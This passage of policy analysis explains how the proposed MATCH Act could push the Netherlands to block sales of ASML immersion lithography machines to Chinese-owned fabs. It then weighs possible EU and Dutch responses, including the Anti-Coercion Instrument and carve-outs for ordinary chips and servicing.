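The MATCH Act would give the Dutch the same incentive, because the United States could lift its controls on a country that adopted equivalent ones. So far the Dutch have added licence requirements but continued to approve many sales. To match the Act's controls, they would have to refuse nearly all sales of immersion machines to Chinese-owned fabs, including fabs that make chips for cars and washing machines. If the Dutch agreed and later became more lenient, US officials would have to reimpose their own controls within 60 days.

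The EU could resist with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it answer economic pressure with measures such as tariffs. Using it would require broad support among member states, and the dispute could spread well beyond chips. ASML would also be in a weak position to defy Washington because it depends on American parts and customers. More likely, the Dutch would tighten their own rules before the deadline while seeking exceptions for ordinary chips and for servicing. US officials would then have to decide whether the Dutch rules, with those exceptions, met the bill's test of having "the same practical effect" as the American controls.
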